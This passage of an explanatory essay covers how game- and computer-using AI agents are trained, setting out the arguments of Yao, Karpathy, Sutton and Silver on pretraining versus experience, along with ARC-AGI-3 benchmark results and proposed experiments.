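In the final stage, the model plays the game itself and the expert program judges every step. This addresses the main weakness of cloning, because the program can give the right action in situations that arise only from the model's own mistakes. The model learns partly by imitating these corrections and partly by GRPO-style reinforcement learning, in which the program scores a group of proposed actions. Training gives more weight to steps where a mistake would do more harm. The model therefore gets feedback throughout a game of several hundred steps instead of a single reward at the end.

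The trained model succeeded in 57.8% of attempts at 45 tasks, 39.7 percentage points more than the best of the much larger models in the comparison. But the game paused every 50 milliseconds to wait for a decision, so the result is little evidence of the model's speed. The method also needs access to each game's internal data and a program that can already play the game. Most commercial 3D games do not provide that data, though browser games can.

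### Learning from recordings and learning from reward

Reward has a much smaller part in these systems than it had in DQN.

| System | Starting point | Recorded play | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Random weights | None | All of the training, from the game's score |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini Flash-Lite | People playing ten environments | A later stage with checked tasks, then practice that a model judges |
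| Lumine | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 1,731 hours, plus smaller sets | None |
| Lumine 2 | Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | More than 10,000 hours across 134 games | None mentioned in the developers' summary |
| Apprentice | Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 1,125 episodes played by programs | A later stage, with rewards from the programs |

Cyberpunk 2077 has no running score like Breakout's, and an agent pressing random keys would not get through its opening missions, so Lumine 2 learned from recordings of gameplay instead of by trial and error. Even 10,000 hours of recordings is little more than one year of play, while OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years.

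Imitation is a disadvantage when the goal is to play as well as possible, because an agent trained only to imitate has no reward to make it prefer an unfamiliar move to a common human mistake. DQN and VPT, which both trained on reward, outperformed people at some tasks. The Lumine agents have done best at finishing stories, where playing about as well as an ordinary person is enough.

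## Explanations of why language models changed the approach

DQN, OpenAI Five and QWeb started from random weights, while most of the recent agents start from a pretrained model. People who worked on both kinds of agent disagree about why the change helped. Some credit the knowledge pretraining provides, and others could point to the large growth in computing power. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks building on language models is a mistake in the long run.

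### Yao: priors first, algorithm last

Shunyu Yao, who led the work on CALM and ReAct, makes the case for pretraining in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's priors. Researchers long worked mostly on algorithms, and Yao points out that the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, covers little else.

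OpenAI then gave more attention to environments. According to Yao, it planned to turn the internet and the computer into a game, through projects such as Universe and World of Bits, and then solve that game with a good algorithm. OpenAI beat Dota 2 this way, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and an agent trained in one domain could not work in another. Yao concludes that the agents lacked priors, which researchers could get from language pretraining, a process unrelated to reinforcement learning. He now ranks priors first, environments second and algorithms last, the reverse of the field's old priorities.

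Several experiments support ranking priors first. Pix2act and VPT both did far worse when they started from random weights. These results show the value of a prior, but not always one from language, since VPT learned from Minecraft videos and pix2act from screenshots of web pages. CALM and WebShop are better evidence for Yao's narrower claim about language priors, because their agents did much worse with random weights in place of a pretrained language model's.

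The choice of algorithm is less important only when the agent starts with a good prior. WebGym's very simple learning rule worked well with a model that could already do some of the tasks. But in Minecraft, where the agents started from scratch, DreamerV3 succeeded where PPO and Rainbow failed.

Algorithms may also matter again as tasks get longer. A Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Eric Jang, who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo with modern tools, compares simple reinforcement learning on a language model with AlphaGo's search. Simple reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to a correct answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, so the network can learn from each one.

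### Why empty boxes can help

Pretraining alone did not make language models good at control tasks. CALM still needed long practice on every new game. Yao found this odd, since people can play a new game fairly well right away. His explanation is that people think before they act. A player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous and no weapon is in sight, so there may be one in a locked chest.

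ReAct's thoughts are extra actions, and in classical theory extra useless actions make learning harder. Yao illustrates this with boxes. Suppose you may open one of two boxes, one of which holds $1 million. Choosing at random is worth $500,000 on average. With n more empty boxes, it is worth

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{n+2}$$

which is $1,000 for 998 extra boxes and approaches zero as n grows. The number of possible thoughts is practically unlimited, so adding them ought to be a terrible deal.

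Yao's answer is that the agent has seen such boxes before, in all kinds of games, and that opening the right empty ones prepares it to find the money. Two features of ReAct make this possible. An agent that has written a thought can still choose an action afterwards, and a pretrained model doesn't pick its thoughts at random. Writing z for a thought, the chance of taking action a in situation s is

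$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,P(a\mid s,z)$$

An untrained network's thought z is noise, so its chance of choosing the money box stays at one half. If a pretrained model usually writes a relevant thought, and such a thought raises the chance to 90%, the expected payoff is about $900,000.

Thinking can help only if the situation contains a clue. It can't distinguish two identical boxes, but it can help with a chest in a dungeon, where there are plenty of hints. Yao calls his account intuitive and apologises for not fully making sense of it. The evidence is also mixed, since written thoughts helped PaLM in ALFWorld but extra thinking did not consistently help models play Atari games.

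### Karpathy: agents came too early

Andrej Karpathy, who helped build World of Bits, gives a similar account in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He calls the whole period of training agents on games "a misstep". He wanted something like an accountant that could do office work on a computer, and did not see how games would lead there. His own web agents failed because they pressed keys and clicked at random and too rarely earned a reward, so more computing power would have been wasted on them. They lacked what he calls the power of representation, meaning a network that already turns words and images into useful internal patterns. Developers now get this from a language model before training an agent to use a computer.

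"Misstep" is too harsh in one respect, because the methods stayed in use after the early agents. PPO, for example, was used to train both OpenAI Five and the later UI-TARS-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that the work on agents started too soon, but says focused effort can still make considerable progress before it stalls.

Karpathy is less enthusiastic than Yao about the knowledge models gain from pretraining. He thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds general abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt. In his view, the facts may even hold agents back, because models rely on them and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken search for tea in Pokémon is a small example of this reliance. He would like researchers to find a way to remove some of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving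 ability.

### How far more computing alone would go

Casey Chu of OpenAI guessed that the computing used for training had grown 100,000-fold since World of Bits. That could suggest that the old methods simply needed more computing, but the guess includes pretraining, so it doesn't separate the effect of more computing from the effect of pretraining. Separating them would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had used the same amount of computing on practice alone.

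For blind trial and error, arithmetic gives a rough answer. If a random agent has a 1 in b chance of taking the right action at each step, a task of n steps needs about bⁿ attempts for one success. With N attempts, the longest task it can expect to complete is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln N}{\ln b}$$

On a page where 1 action in 120 is right, making 100,000 times as many attempts lets an agent complete tasks about 2.4 steps longer (ln 100,000 / ln 120). An agent that could just manage the four-step email task would now manage one of about six steps. A prior lowers b, the effective number of choices at each step, instead of raising N, the number of attempts. If it gives the right action a 1 in 2 chance, a million attempts would produce about one success on a 20-step task. Without the prior, a million attempts would not reliably complete three steps.

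This calculation assumes that the only reward comes at the end and that practice on one task does not help with another. Researchers can change the first condition by adding intermediate rewards, as for OpenAI Five and DreamerV3, and the second by training on many tasks together, as with CC-Net. More practice can therefore achieve a lot when somebody has built a suitable series of rewards, which supports Yao's ranking of the environment as second in importance. Nobody had built such a series for ordinary websites.

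AlphaStar performed weakly without human data, but that result came from a much shorter training run than the full system's, so it doesn't show whether enough practice could replace human data.

### Sutton and Silver: human data as a ceiling

In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton rejects the idea that pretraining provides a prior. He defines prior knowledge as an initial belief about what is true, which requires some way of finding out what is true. A reinforcement learning agent can test its beliefs because the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. Sutton argues that this training doesn't define a right thing to say, so there is no truth for the model to have initial beliefs about.

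Sutton also argues that language models do not learn from what happens to them. A model can predict a user's reply, but it does not change if the user answers differently. People become useful in a job by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, and he thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent all this beforehand.

Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that this is always possible in principle but has always turned out badly. He had argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He suspects that researchers who start with human knowledge become attached to it.

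*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the argument more moderately. Its history partly matches Yao's. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning mastered simulations with one clear reward but did not extend to open-ended problems, and that human data brought a much wider range of abilities. In their view, agents also lost the ability to discover things for themselves in the change. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human games, found strategies that changed how people play.

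In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training an agent on human judgments limits its performance, because it gets no credit for a strategy that its judges undervalue. They want rewards to come from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a tutoring agent would be rewarded based on its student's exam result instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson. It would also keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

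Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion (blog post *Era of Experience*, 2026). Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

### Replies to the dissent

Sutton's point about truth applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training can supply the missing goal. WebRL, for example, rewarded its agent for completing tasks, which gave the agent's actions a right and a wrong outcome. Patel made a similar point about models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Using websites falls somewhere in between, because a website is human-made and follows rules, but an agent often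 has to click a button to find out what it does.

Silver and Sutton's examples begin with human data. AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 proofs formalised by people and then generated 100 million more. DeepSeek's reasoning model began as a pretrained language model. They also count agents that use a computer through its ordinary interface among the first signs of the new era they describe. Their paper is therefore compatible with training language models further by reinforcement, though they would like the human contribution to shrink.

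Karpathy replied to the comparison with animals by noting that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so it does not learn this by trial and error. The ability comes from evolution, and Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" that researchers can actually carry out. Patel reasonably objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, too little to store much knowledge, so it must mostly provide a way of learning. Karpathy answered that pretraining also provides some ability to learn.

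Patel responded to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, according to a collection of quotes from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He also compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end. He expects language models to reach human-level intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's ideas.

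None of these replies provides a way for an agent to keep learning on the job. An ordinary user's corrections do not immediately change the weights of a model such as ChatGPT agent. One reply in the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is that the whole system can learn even if the model inside it doesn't, as with Voyager's library of programs. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning also allows for this, since it includes agents that adapt through the text in their context as well as those that update their weights.

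### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Pokémon is a poor test of whether a model can learn something new if the model has already read guides to the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 original games designed to avoid this problem. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

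The designers tried every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it without help. The often-quoted human score of 100% means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

A level's score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful first-time player needs h moves and the agent needs a, the score is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

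with a cap for agents that beat the human figure. An agent that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first two levels together make up 3/15 of the score. An agent that finishes only those two, with twice the human number of moves, gets 0.25 × 3/15 = 5%. The rule makes blind search expensive.

A small image network, trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, won a preview contest in August 2025. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had visited. Both searched for a winning combination by trying as many actions as possible. Seven months later, the strongest language models scored under 1% on the full benchmark. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

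| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (preview) | Small network with reinforcement learning | 12.58% |
| August 2025 (preview) | Search through a map of screens | 6.71% |
| March 2026 (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March 2026 (launch) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March 2026 (launch) | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
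| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The preview used three other hidden games, so the small network did not necessarily beat the language models by the margin shown. Still, the launch scores fit Sutton's argument. An agent that finished only the first of five levels at human speed would score 6.7%, and models trained on much of the internet averaged less than a tenth of that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

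By September the result had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording positions, rules and planned moves, and revised its play as it learned the game. This is strong evidence, at least within a single game, against Sutton's claim that language models do not change in response to what happens. However, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 plus a small bonus for a person.

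Memory made a surprisingly large difference to Astra's scores. It scored at most 62.7% with a simple harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. With that system, it still scored 96.7% when the reasoning setting was "none", so extra thinking before each move mattered far less than keeping a record of what had happened. The simple harness may also have lowered earlier scores. After Opus 5 reached 30%, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat it with different settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

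It isn't clear what caused the rise. The scored games are secret, but 25 others are public, and a developer could generate thousands in the same style and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. The benchmark's designers suspected something similar with their earlier puzzles, when a Gemini model used the puzzles' colour code without having been given it. If practice on similar games caused the rise, ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that experience matters as well as pretraining.

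Pretraining is not enough by itself. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 61.3% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark, but scored only 2.82% on the games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Still, even Tufa Labs, which won the preview with a small network, has moved towards language models. It won a 2026 ARC Prize contest in June with an open model of 27 billion weights that wrote Python programs. The team found that its hand-made tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and image input. The failure of the tools fits Sutton's bitter lesson, though the lesson gives little reason to expect the choice of model.

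### Experiments that would separate the views

Yao and Sutton agree that agents trained from scratch have transferred badly, but they disagree about whether experience alone could fix this. Sutton told Patel that no area of modern machine learning has good transfer, and that people produce what transfer exists by adjusting their systems until they work.

The pix2act comparison doesn't settle this question, because the network with random weights received no extra practice to make up for the missing pretraining. Researchers could test it by giving two copies of one network the same total computing budget. One would spend most of it on pretraining and the rest on practice. The other would spend it all on practice in thousands of games and websites, arranged from easy to hard, with no human recordings. Both would then attempt websites that neither had used. Sutton's position would look much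 stronger if the practice-only network's disadvantage shrank steadily as the budget grew, and Yao's would look much stronger if it stayed large.

Testing whether human data imposes a ceiling requires a task in which people are far from the best possible result. AlphaZero, which succeeded without human games, is the obvious precedent. Finishing a video game as fast as possible would be a suitable test for an agent that controls a screen. Researchers would train one agent from human play and one from scratch, continue until neither improved, and compare their best times. VPT and DreamerV3 cannot provide this comparison because they used different controls. The ceiling matters less for office work, where an agent that books the right flight as reliably as a careful person does what its user wants, even if it discovers nothing new.

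A test of learning on the job could have two copies of an agent work for the same company for several months. One would keep its weights fixed and write notes, while the other would also update its weights from the results of its work. Repeating some tasks from the first week at the end would show whether the second copy had forgotten how to do them. Yao also asks for tests of this kind, objecting that benchmarks treat every task as independent, whereas a software engineer gets better at fixing a program as she becomes familiar with it. If notes worked as well as new weights, an agent would not need to retrain to learn, and Sutton's remaining argument would be about efficiency.

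A developer could also determine how much ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on practice with similar games by training a model without any ARC-like games and comparing its score with the released version's. A much lower score would mean that such practice explains much of the rise since March. If the score stayed near 100%, the model would have learned to handle unfamiliar games from other training.
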